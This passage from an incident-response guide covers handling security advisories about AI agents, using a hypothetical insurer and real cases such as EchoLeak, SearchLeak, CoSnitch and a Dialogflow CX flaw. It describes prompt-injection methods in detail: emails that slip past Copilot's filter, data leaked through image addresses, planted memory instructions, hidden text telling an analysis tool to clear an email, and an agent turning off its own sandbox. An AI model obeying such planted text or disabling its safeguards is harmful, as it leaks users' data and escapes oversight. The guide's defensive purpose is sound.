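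Employees who use the agent or work alongside it come next, and they need an instruction they can follow without understanding the flaw. In January 2026 Jason Grad, the head of a 20-person technology company, sent staff a late-night warning about the agent now called OpenClaw: "Please keep Clawdbot off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts." Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes the message from a Wired report. The message used the name employees would have seen on social media at the time, which matters because the product has changed its name twice.

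The organisation can also say in its message what it doesn't know yet. When the European Parliament disabled AI features on work devices in February 2026, its technical support desk told members that it was still assessing how much data the features shared with service providers. The desk considered it "safer to keep such features disabled" until that was clear, according to Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The Parliament was taking a precaution, not responding to a known attack, but the same approach works for an advisory.

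The insurer's first message to customer service staff might be:

> Subject: Email agent is off. Please answer customers yourselves
>
> At 02:40 this morning we switched off the agent that answers customer emails. Its vendor has reported a security flaw that could let someone obtain other customers' details by sending the agent a specially written email.
>
> We do not know yet whether anyone has used the flaw against us. We are checking the agent's records now.
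>
> Please answer emails from the shared mailbox until further notice. Do not turn the agent back on, and do not use another AI tool in its place.
>
> If an email looks strange, leave it where it is and phone the security desk on [number]. Phone the same number if a customer has received someone else's information. Do not ask the customer to forward it.
>
> Your team leader will have a short text for customers who ask about this. Please do not discuss it outside the company.
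>
> I will write again at 09:00, even if we have no news.
>
> [Name], incident commander

The script for support staff should be short enough to read aloud: "We have switched off our automatic email replies while we check a security problem. A member of staff will answer your message. We're still finding out whether it affected any customer information." Staff shouldn't add that the customer's data is safe, because nobody knows that yet. They also need a phone number for questions the script doesn't cover. A formal notice to customers comes later because it takes more work.

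Executives get a separate briefing, ideally on one page. It should cover what data the agent could reach, what the team has stopped, what is still uncertain and what the executives have to decide. At the insurer, they might have to approve overtime to handle the extra 400 emails a day. The lawyers should add any notification deadline that may already be running.

After that, the commander sends updates at fixed times. Microsoft observes that people can tolerate problems but not uncertainty about whether anyone is in control, and advises responders to separate what they know from what they suspect. Even when there is no news, the support team learns from the update that the agent will stay off for the afternoon, and the engineers don't have to answer the same question from several managers.

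Throughout the response, someone keeps a decision log. Each entry records the time, the decision, who made it, and what that person knew. The first entry that night might be: "02:40, duty engineer stopped agent and revoked tokens. Advisory confirmed on vendor's website. Owner and deputy unreachable. No sign of misuse in the last hour's logs; earlier logs not checked." If a regulator asks three months later why the insurer acted as it did, they can see what the engineer knew at 02:40. The log also helps a commander hand over to a colleague.

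### Keeping the incident channel out of the agent's reach

Many companies give an AI assistant access to employees' email, chat and shared documents so that it can answer questions about them. If an advisory concerns that assistant, the response plan may be among the documents it can read. An attacker who can steer the assistant could ask it for everything it can find about the investigation. Even without an attacker, an employee might ask the assistant why a service is down and receive a summary of the lawyers' draft advice.

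*Out-of-Band or Out of Luck*, a podcast from the secure messaging vendor ArmorText, describes human attackers who search email and chat for the response plan and join incident calls. It quotes FBI advice to plan for "out-of-band" communication, meaning channels separate from the usual ones, in case attackers have compromised email and internet telephony. An attacker may get the same information through an AI assistant without logging in to the chat system.

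An assistant may also be in the incident channel because someone added it to help. BigPanda's *AI Incident Assistant*, the documentation for an IT troubleshooting product, explains that staff can question the assistant in any channel where an administrator has configured it. This is convenient during an ordinary outage, but if a disclosed flaw affects the assistant or something it reads from, responders should remove it from the channel and remove any automatic note-taker from their calls.

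Hudak (2022), in *To OOB, or Not to OOB?*, recommends that the separate channel use none of the organisation's normal infrastructure. It should offer email, voice, live chat, one-way messaging to large groups, and file storage. The organisation has to set it up and test it before an incident. NHI Mgmt Group's *How should organisations set up out-of-band communications for incident response?* adds that the channel needs its own login system, an owner, and criteria for when to start using it. If responders sign in with their usual company accounts, an attacker who controls the identity system can also get into the channel.

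The insurer does not need a complete second set of systems for every advisory. Its support agent reads one mailbox and the policy records, so the team can use a chat room that the agent has no credentials for. The team does have to be careful with the shared customer mailbox, because if a manager sends the support script or the list of suspicious emails there before the agent has stopped, the agent will read them and might even reply. If the flaw is in a company-wide assistant or the identity system, the insurer should move to the fully separate channel immediately. It should also keep the phone numbers and the response plan there, with a printed copy for the duty engineer.

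### Confidentiality and legal privilege

A vendor sometimes warns customers about a flaw before publishing it, so that they can protect themselves while the vendor finishes the repair. If the warning leaks, attackers can use it against customers who haven't acted yet. Many security teams mark such information with Traffic Light Protocol labels, which limit how far recipients may share it. TLP:RED restricts it to the individuals who received it. TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share it with people in their organisation who need to know, and TLP:AMBER also lets them share it with the organisation's clients who need to know.

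A red label could stop the duty engineer from telling the incident commander why the agent has to be switched off, so the insurer should ask the vendor to name a team as the recipient instead of one person, or to relax the label. Support staff don't need to know the technique. The insurer can tell them that it has switched off the agent for security reasons and will explain later. It shouldn't invent a cover story such as routine maintenance, which would make staff less alert to strange emails and look bad afterwards. If the insurer believes the law requires it to notify someone before the vendor's publication date, its lawyers have to settle that with the vendor quickly.

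Legal privilege protects certain communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure to courts or opponents. The rules vary widely between countries and often protect less than companies expect. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege did not cover advice from in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, although the bank had commissioned it through outside lawyers. The court found that the bank would have wanted a very similar report for business reasons anyway.

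Copying a lawyer into every message is therefore unlikely to protect much. It is better to keep the decision log factual and write it on the assumption that a regulator will read it. Requests for legal advice, and the answers, belong in a separate folder that only the people who need the advice can open. For example, the log would record that the organisation does not know whether the agent sent a particular file, while a question to the lawyers about liability if it did would go in the folder.

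### What responders can hand to AI tools

AI can save responders a lot of reading. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using it to gather data for the first assessment, summarise evidence and draft incident reports. When responding to incidents, Microsoft uses it to condense long discussions and to examine more model outputs than a human team could. OpenAI says agents can also help reconstruct what happened and recommend how to contain it.

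At the insurer, an AI tool could read a month's 12,000 conversations and pick out emails that seem to contain instructions to the agent. But one of those emails might include hidden text describing it as an approved security test and instructing the tool to mark it as harmless. The Coalition recommends running such tools in an isolated environment. That limits what a hijacked tool can do, but the tool's summary may still be wrong, so staff should check a sample of the conversations it cleared as well as those it flagged. Where an ordinary database query is enough, it is safer, because text in an email cannot make it skip a row. A query could, for example, list every conversation in which the agent retrieved more than one policy.

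Some containment can also run automatically. In a hypothetical example from the AI Safety Institute, a planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods from a warehouse in the middle of the night. Staff notice only after the shipment has left. A rule blocking unscheduled night-time shipments would have prevented this, and managers could approve it in advance because its effects are limited and easy to reverse.

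The insurer could easily face one of the ambiguous incidents that OpenAI would leave to people. Suppose the log shows that the agent sent a policyholder's details to an email address that isn't on file. The policyholder may have written from a new account, or a stranger may have tricked the agent. Both would leave the same entries in the log, so even a better model couldn't tell which had happened, but a member of staff could phone the policyholder and ask.

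Ambiguous cases also require deciding who should bear a risk. Leaving the agent on may expose some customers' data, and turning it off may delay help for others. An AI tool can set out the options, but the incident commander should make the decision because they have to answer for it.

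## Deciding whether an advisory applies and how urgent it is

Most advisories that reach the security mailbox need no special action, but a few need it within the hour. Reviewers can usually tell them apart by asking six questions in this order:

1. Does the organisation run the product in an affected version?
2. Is the vulnerable function switched on?
3. Can content from outsiders reach it?
4. What data and actions lie behind it?
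5. Is anyone exploiting it?
6. Does a fix exist?

If the organisation doesn't use the product or the function, or outsiders can't reach it, the review can normally end there, with the reason recorded in the decision log. Otherwise, the remaining answers determine how fast to act.

A reviewer who can't answer a question should assume the worse answer until someone has checked. CISA's guide to prioritising vulnerabilities (2022) has no "unknown" option and instead uses the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence. There is still little such evidence for agents.

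### Finding out whether the flaw applies

The inventory should show the version, but a matching version number does not prove that an attack would work. For example, Zammad, an open-source helpdesk system, had a flaw that let outsiders hijack a user's session and run code on the server. Intruder's *CVE-2026-102489* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, lists versions 6.3.0 to 6.5.4 as exploitable. Versions 7.0.0 to 7.1.3 contain the same flaw, but conditions in their environment prevent its use. A company running 6.5 should upgrade or take the server offline immediately, while one running 7.1 has much less to worry about.

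The flaw may also be in a function that few customers use. In September 2026, the website software project Drupal published an advisory, *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), about a cross-site scripting flaw in its AI chatbot module, which lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser. The flaw affects only sites that use structured results with an older kind of agent setup, and the attacker must first plant a prompt injection in the site's editorial content. Drupal scored the risk at 10 out of 25, noting that an attack would be complex and require broad permissions, and that no public attack code existed. A site where a few trusted editors write everything could probably wait for its next routine update, but one that publishes text from outside contributors should update sooner.

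With ordinary software, reviewers mostly check whether outsiders can connect to it over a network. With an agent, they also have to check whether it reads anything an outsider wrote, such as emails, web pages, shared documents or support tickets.

A CVE record may cover only one of these routes. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool for running coding agents on a developer's computer. According to the CVE record, an outside machine could pretend to be local and take control of the agent, but only if the user had opened the tool's port to the outside, for instance through a tunnel. OX, the security firm that reported the flaw, said that planted text could also prompt the agent to call the tool's own interface and turn off its sandbox, the barrier that stops it from writing files outside its workspace. A team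 that read only the CVE record might find the port closed and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

To work out what an attacker could reach through the flaw, reviewers should look at everything the agent's credentials allow, even if the agent normally does much less.

A flaw described as "fixed" may still be present in the latest release. In November 2026, it became public that attackers had used a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical scans. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reported that the maintainers had fixed the bug, but *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that no patched release existed. Both could be true if the maintainers had repaired the source code but not yet published a new version. In that case, an administrator who installed the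 latest release would still have been vulnerable.

### What the scoring aids measure

Four public aids help with the question of urgency. Each measures something different.

| Aid | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Severity from 0 to 10, based on how hard the attack is and how much damage it could do | Usually, anything about a particular customer's setup |
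| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | The estimated probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | How much harm an attack would do |
| CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities | Confirmation that attackers have used the flaw or tried to | Flaws with no CVE, and attacks nobody has reported |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | A recommended action, from a decision tree | Any harm the tree doesn't ask about |

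A flaw can have a high CVSS score but a low EPSS probability. In April 2026 Zammad disclosed a flaw in its AI Agent feature that could let an attacker run code on the server. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31421* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 8.7 (high). The score's components show that an attack would be complex and require high privileges and a user's participation, but the damage would be severe. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-34724* (2026) gives an EPSS probability of only 0.06%. This makes sense because the attacker must be able to influence a setting that normally only senior administrators control.

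EPSS is probably less useful for prompt injection. It is trained on exploitation that sensors have recorded, and few sensors would detect an instruction hidden in an email.

SSVC asks a few questions and ends in an action. One tree, in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, is meant for organisations that deploy software. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosures. Its tree asks about:

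- **Exploitation:** none, a public demonstration, or active attacks.
- **Exposure:** small, controlled or open. Email servers count as open.
- **Automation:** whether an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it.
- **Human impact:** low to very high, combining danger to people with damage to the organisation's essential work.

Each of the 72 possible combinations leads to one of four outcomes. "Defer" means do nothing for now, and "scheduled" means act during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means put all resources into the fix and pause normal operations if necessary.

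CISA's *BOD 26-04*, issued to US federal agencies in June 2026, uses a shorter decision tree based on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* shows the resulting deadlines of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade. In some of the worst cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker has already got in.

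Exposure greatly affects the deadline for a fix. If a flaw isn't on the exploited list but attackers can automate its exploitation and gain total control, an agency has three days to fix a publicly exposed system and 60 days to fix one that outsiders can't reach.

### Why severity scores mislead for agents

A published CVSS score is normally the same for every customer, but customers attach different connectors to the same agent. CVE-2026-24299, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is rated medium, so a team that handled advisories strictly by severity would leave it until after every high and critical one.

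How much an attacker could gain from a flaw in an AI assistant depends on what the customer has connected to it. One company may let its assistant search only public brochures, while another lets it search mailboxes, personnel files and a customer database. A flaw that leaks whatever the assistant can read would be a minor embarrassment for the first company but could be a disaster for the second. The risk is also higher if the assistant can send messages, because an attacker could use them to get the data out.

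CVSS lets customers adjust a score for their own environment, but most organisations don't do this, according to the security vendor Cogent. A simpler remedy would be for the insurer to mark every agent in the inventory that reads outsiders' text, can reach customer records and can send messages. Any advisory that affects a marked agent would then get a full review on the day it arrived, even if its score was medium.

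High scores can also exaggerate the danger. The flaw in Zammad's AI Agent feature scored 8.7, though few attackers could have used it. The session-hijacking flaw, which helped an attacker take over a real server, scored only slightly higher, at 9.4 on the same version of the scale.

### How fast attackers now move

That server belonged to the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which finds flaws in other organisations' systems and warns them. Its response team, DIVD CSIRT, opened a case titled "When, not if..." on 22 September 2026 and a second case about Zammad two days later. According to Intruder's entry, an automated attack run by AI agents had combined the session flaw with another previously unknown flaw and gone from hijacking a session to full administrator control within seconds. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026)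 adds that the attacker stole data and moved on to other services.

Both Zammad flaws and the MONAI Label flaw were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a fix was available. Amazon has published a detailed account of the MONAI Label flaw. On 10 September, its researchers found an attacker's server open to the internet, with the full history of its AI agents' work. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing security. The operator had given them a list of university servers in East Asia and the goal "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a machine), but did not choose the individual steps.

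The attacker's AI agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps trying to get into one university's database and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server, but failed both times. On the third target, they found MONAI Label and tested its upload feature. About 11 minutes after they began mapping the application, they were writing files where they should not have been able to, according to *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). They took full control of the server, and the attacker later used the same flaw against a second university. Amazon's CJ Moses, quoted by Greig, warned that many security teams take longer than 11 minutes to assess an alert by hand.

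CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November, more than ten weeks after the attack, so a reviewer who checked the list before then would not have found it.

These cases are strong evidence that AI agents can find and exploit new flaws very quickly. They are weaker evidence about the time between a patch and the first attack, because no patch deadline could have prevented a zero-day attack. Still, attackers can learn roughly where to look from an advisory or a patch, which should make the agents' work easier. CISA writes more cautiously that AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have after a patch comes out.

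Criminals also have a reason to attack quickly. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had planned mass attacks with a zero-day exploit that it had probably built with AI. Google's John Hultquist told Help Net Security that extortionists constantly need new victims, so they find it hard to keep using a secret flaw for long and do best by attacking many targets quickly (*Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, 2026). An insurer could therefore be hit in a mass attack even if nobody would target it specifically.

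Many organisations still give themselves weeks to patch. The US directive's deadlines are shorter than those of most mature companies, according to IANS's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), and they count weekends and holidays. Agencies had from Friday 2 October to Monday 5 October to deal with the Zammad flaw, and their deadline for MONAI Label fell on Thanksgiving. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, will require providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Some agent vendors will therefore have to meet similar deadlines, which may also benefit their other customers.

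A patch deadline of two or four weeks is no longer enough by itself to protect an agent that reads outsiders' text. Rushing every patch is also risky, because an update may fail to fix the flaw, as happened with Langflow, or may add new permissions. It is better to set two deadlines, one of hours for containment and one of days for a tested repair. Once the vulnerable function is off, engineers have time to check that the new version works. A deadline of weeks is still reasonable for software that no outsider's content can reach.

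### The insurer's case

Suppose the hypothetical insurer receives an advisory at 09:00 on a Tuesday. The advisory says that a specially written email can make the policy connector return other customers' records. A researcher has published a demonstration, but nobody has reported any attacks.

| Question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Affected. The insurer installed this version of the connector 45 days ago |
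| Function | On. The agent uses policy search to answer customers |
| Outsiders' content | Anyone can email the agent |
| Data and actions | Names, addresses and cover of all policyholders, and the ability to send replies |
| Exploitation | A public demonstration, no known attacks |
| Fix | The engineer has to confirm with the connector's supplier which version contains one |

In CERT/CC's deployment tree, exploitation is "public demonstration" and exposure is "open". The attack is also automatable, because an attacker can find insurers' customer service addresses online, adapt the demonstration, and email it to all of them, and the agents will open the email without anyone clicking. The attack may work only some of the time, since a model's responses vary, but an attacker can keep sending emails until one succeeds.

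Human impact is harder to judge. The leak would not stop the insurer from doing its essential work, so the rating depends on the harm to people. The tree has no category for loss of privacy. CISA's guide, which uses a similar scale, sets a high threshold for material harm. For example, financial losses must be likely to bankrupt several people, and psychological harm must be widespread and serious enough to require counselling. By those standards, the impact is probably low, or at most medium.

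| Human impact | Outcome with a public demonstration | Outcome if attacks begin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Medium | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| High | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Very high | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

The published tree's outcome is therefore "scheduled", meaning the insurer would fix the connector during its next regular maintenance. This is too slow, because until then anyone who copied the demonstration could ask for strangers' records, and a leaked address could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner.

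The insurer can change the tree. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* allows teams to reflect their own appetite for risk, as long as they document their choices and apply them consistently. The insurer could add a rule that any flaw that lets outsiders obtain other customers' personal data counts as high impact. The outcome would then be "out-of-cycle", or "immediate" if attacks begin. The insurer should write this rule before an advisory arrives, so that nobody can adjust the impact to get the answer they want.

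The US directive's tree is stricter in this case. The flaw isn't on the exploited list, but the agent is exposed and the attack is automatable. If the attacker gains only partial control or limited information, the deadline is 14 days. Disclosure of everything on the vulnerable system counts as total impact, which shortens the deadline to three days. The insurer should assume total impact unless the connector limits which records an email can retrieve, so a federal agency in its position would have until Friday. The directive doesn't bind the insurer, but Friday is a sensible target for the repair.

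These deadlines are all for the repair, and the insurer shouldn't leave policy search running in the meantime. The duty engineer has standing authority to turn off the policy connector, and should do so that morning, once they have confirmed the advisory through the supplier's website. If no fix exists yet, the connector stays off.

The 45 days add to the urgency. "No known attacks" means only that nobody has reported one. The insurer keeps its tool-call logs for 30 days, so the records for the first 15 days are gone, and it loses another day's records every day until someone saves them.

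The engineer should record the time of each answer in the decision log, because the answers can change quickly. If the supplier reports attacks at noon, the insurer needs to go through the decision tree again.

### Flaws with no CVE

CISA publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and technical impact for each CVE. A flaw without a CVE number has no such answers and no EPSS score, so reviewers have to answer the decision tree's questions themselves, using the advisory or the researcher's write-up.

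Sometimes a CVE number is published only after the fix. Zammad's *ZAA-2026-06* (2026), an advisory dated 4 March, described a critical flaw that let logged-in users, including customers, insert their own commands into database queries. It named the fixed versions but listed the CVE as "pending". DeepSeek fixed its harness on 27 August, and a third party, VulnCheck, published the CVE record on 8 September. A team that waited for its scanner to match that CVE would have lost 12 days, during which anyone could compare the old and new code.

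### Disputed and false reports

Vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about whether something is a flaw. A vendor may call it expected behaviour or consider the attack unrealistic, as GitHub did at first with the report about its Copilot agent. The insurer can act without settling that disagreement, but it needs to know whether a stranger can get at its customers' records. If so, it has a reason to switch something off, even if the vendor considers the behaviour expected.

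Other reports are wrong, and AI has made them easy to produce. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after receiving a large number of invalid ones, many written by AI. Such reports can look professional while describing functions that don't exist. But reviewers shouldn't dismiss a report just because it seems to be written by AI, since AI agents also find real flaws, as they did in MONAI Label.

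The insurer can catch many false reports by checking whether the function named in the report exists in the version it runs, whether the supplier has confirmed the flaw through a channel the insurer already knew, and whether the report includes steps that someone else can repeat. If the claim is plausible and the connector gives access to sensitive data, the insurer can turn off the connector while it checks.

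The most useful check is to try the attack on the test copy of the agent, using fake policyholder records. The tester should read any attack code first and run it on an isolated machine without real credentials, because some supposed demonstrations contain malware aimed at the people who test them. If the agent returns a fake policyholder's record, the attack works. A failed attempt is weaker evidence because the model may respond differently next time, so the tester should repeat the attack with different wording before anyone closes the report.

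## Flaws in agents that the vendor runs

Testing an attack is much less useful when the vendor runs the agent, because the vendor has often fixed the flaw before customers hear about it. Customers can't install or inspect a fix made on the vendor's servers. They could try the published attack on a test account, but if it failed, they would learn only that the service now blocks that version. Their main job is to find out what happened before the fix, and the vendor holds most of the evidence.

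### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack works. The attacker words the email as a normal request to a human reader, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter misses it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it adds an image to its answer and puts confidential data in the image's web address. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data out. Copilot's settings blocked images from unknown sites, so the attack used a Microsoft Teams service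 on the approved list. The attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Aim's Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the newness of this kind of flaw and the time it took to involve the right Microsoft teams.

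Copilot remained vulnerable for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw, and customers did not know. Microsoft said that customers were unaffected and did not need to do anything. Nobody has reported a real attack, but customers had little evidence besides Microsoft's statement.

### The Copilot disclosures of 2026

In early 2026, a fault that involved no attacker caused Copilot Chat to summarise emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite confidentiality labels that should have kept Copilot from processing them. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in February and said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. The fault would still have been a problem for a company that had promised a client to keep certain emails away from AI tools.

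On 7 May Microsoft disclosed three critical Copilot flaws. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* shows how little such a notice may contain. It credits a Microsoft employee with finding the flaw and gives a severity score of 7.5, whose components show that an attacker needed neither an account nor a click from the victim. It describes the weakness only as "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements", meaning that Copilot failed to make some special input harmless. It does not state when the flaw appeared, when Microsoft fixed it or which data an attacker could have obtained. Both this notice and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* state that customers need not act. The third flaw, CVE-2026-33111, affected Copilot Chat in the Edge browser, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws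 That Could Expose Sensitive Data*.

Microsoft has used the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" for at least five flaws this year, so responders should track them by CVE number. The first, which CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates to January, scored 9.3. Another, from March, also affected software on customers' devices. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists older versions of the Copilot app for Android as vulnerable. Anyone who assumed Microsoft had fixed every flaw with that title on its own servers might have left employees' phones without the update.

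The June flaw is known as SearchLeak. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice dated 4 June, rates it critical although its CVSS score is only 6.5. The notice lists the flaw as not exploited and requiring no action from customers. Later that month, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explained the attack, which researchers at the security company Varonis had found. If an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot treated text inside the link as instructions. It could then search the employee's mailbox, calendar and files and send what it found to the attacker through Bing's image search.

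Taler advised security teams to look for Copilot search links containing encoded text, HTML tags or instructions to put data in image addresses. Microsoft's notice did not include this advice, so a customer who closed the case on 4 June would have missed it. When a researcher publishes details of a flaw, someone should reopen the earlier review.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published in August, is the company's third report of a Copilot flaw. It concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which employees may also use at work. One click on a link could make Copilot read a connected Gmail account and send out what it found. Hidden text on a web page could also plant an instruction in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instruction would stay there, even after a password change, until the user deleted it. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft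 fixed it on 18 August 2026.

Microsoft published a notice that day crediting a Varonis researcher and two other people. It, too, includes the standard statement that users don't need to do anything. That is true of the repair, but neither company states whether the fix also cleared instructions that attackers had already planted. Users therefore had good reason to check their stored memory. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026) explains that they can open it from the account button on Copilot's website.

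### Rogue Agent in Dialogflow CX

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer service chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers add Python code to a chatbot. Google ran this code in one environment shared by all the chatbots in a customer's cloud project. Anyone with permission to edit one chatbot could add code that replaced a system file in that environment. They could then read conversations with the project's other chatbots that used Code Blocks, and make those chatbots ask users for their passwords.

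The flaw was harder to exploit than EchoLeak because an outsider would first have needed the editing permission, for example by taking over a developer's account. But an attack would have been very hard to detect. The attacker could restore the chatbot's original code and leave the altered system file in place. Google Cloud's logs did not record the replacement, and customers could not look inside the environment.

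Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and Varonis published its findings on 7 July. A Google spokesperson said the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to act, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). On the same day, Varonis wrote that both companies recommended that customers check their chatbots for suspicious changes. The two statements are compatible if Google meant that customers did not need to install a patch, but a customer who read only Google's statement would probably not have checked anything.

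Varonis recommended searching the logs for updates to playbooks (the workflows that guide a chatbot's conversations) made by people who rarely update them, from unusual addresses, or at unusual times. It also recommended reading the error messages from failed requests, which may contain output from malicious code, and reading every code block now in use.

Searching the log is the most promising check because an attacker had to make at least one update. But the log doesn't show exactly what changed, and an update could look normal if it came from the stolen account of a developer who edits the chatbot daily. Reading the current code would catch an attacker only if their changes were still there. So a suspicious update is a good reason to investigate, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that there was no attack.

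### "No customer action required" and "no evidence of exploitation"

The first phrase is only about the repair, since the fuller wording in Microsoft's May notices is that the vulnerability "requires no customer action to resolve".

How much it means that no attacks are known depends on who looked and where. A researcher can usually see only a test environment and perhaps some clients' systems, so the fact that Varonis knew of no attacks is weak evidence that none happened. The vendor can see much more. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own services, so Microsoft could in principle have searched the logs of those services for signs of the attack. In the Dialogflow case, only Google could inspect the environment where the code ran.

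In their statements, the companies do not say which logs they searched, how far back those logs went or whether an attack would have been visible in them. If a vendor keeps logs for three months and the flaw existed for a year, it can truthfully report no evidence of an attack even if one took place before the logs begin. Google at least hints at this limit by saying "no known indication", but Microsoft does not when it claims that its customers were unaffected.

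The invented insurer could send its vendor these questions:

> Subject: Questions about [CVE number]
>
> We use [product] under contract [reference]. Please tell us:
>
> - when the flaw first appeared in your service, and when the complete fix reached our account
> - whether we had the affected feature switched on during that time
> - which logs you searched for attacks, how far back they go, and whether this attack would show up in them
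> - whether you searched our account specifically, and what you found
> - what we should look for in our own logs
> - whether you have removed anything an attacker could have left behind, such as saved memories, code or access tokens
>
> Please keep all logs for our account from that period until we tell you we no longer need them. We need a first answer by [date], even if it is incomplete.

A small customer may receive only the standard phrases in reply. If so, the insurer should record which questions the vendor did not answer. If the insurer doesn't know when the flaw appeared, it should assume the exposure window began when it first switched on the feature.

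### How a vendor handles a report

Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes a process of detecting and assessing a flaw, developing and testing a fix, deploying it, and reviewing the response. An agent vendor has some extra work at each stage.

**Receiving the report.** The vendor should give the researcher a case number and a named contact, and explain what will happen next. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log*, by a researcher at the security training company Pistachio, describes how this can go wrong. The researcher told Microsoft on 4 July 2025 that Copilot could read a file without recording this in the customer's audit log. On 10 July the researcher found that Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the case status still showed that Microsoft was trying to reproduce the problem. When the researcher asked why, Microsoft changed the status without explaining.

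Staff confirm the flaw by repeating the attack several times, and work out which products and customers it affects. At this stage they also save the vendor's logs, because older entries may soon expire, and search them for earlier attacks. If the flaw is serious, the vendor can switch off the affected feature for everyone while it works on a repair.

Microsoft looks for a flaw's root cause and its variants, then deploys a tested fix to the service without waiting for its monthly update. Looking for variants is especially important with prompt injection because an attacker can reword an email in many ways. A first fix can also be incomplete, as the April fix for EchoLeak was.

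**Coordinating with other vendors.** Many agents share the same design, so an attack on one may work on others. Gruss worried that something like EchoLeak could affect Salesforce's Agentforce and agents connected through MCP. Aim hoped that its publication would alert other vendors, but they would have learned the details at the same time as attackers. If a vendor has good reason to think that another company's product has the same flaw, it should warn that company privately before publishing, directly or through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. However, involving more companies increases the risk of a leak and may delay publication.

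**Choosing a publication date.** Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) asks researchers not to publish a flaw until the vendor has had a chance to fix it, and argues that releasing attack code for an unpatched flaw is never justifiable. The case for waiting is strong while the service is still vulnerable, but much weaker once the vendor has fixed it for everyone, because customers don't need time to install an update before attackers study it, as they do with ordinary software.

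Some vendors nevertheless wait months. The table includes three other Google flaws, with dates from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), GCVE's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import* (2026) and a Google Cloud bulletin (2026).

| Flaw | Complete fix | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Under 6 weeks |
| CoSnitch | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | None |
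| Rogue Agent | June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | Under 6 weeks |
| Dialogflow CX webhooks | February 2025 | 10 December 2025 | More than 9 months |
| Dialogflow CX playbook import | 15 March 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 88 days |
| Google Integration Connectors | 11 December 2025 | 4 September 2026 | Nearly 9 months |

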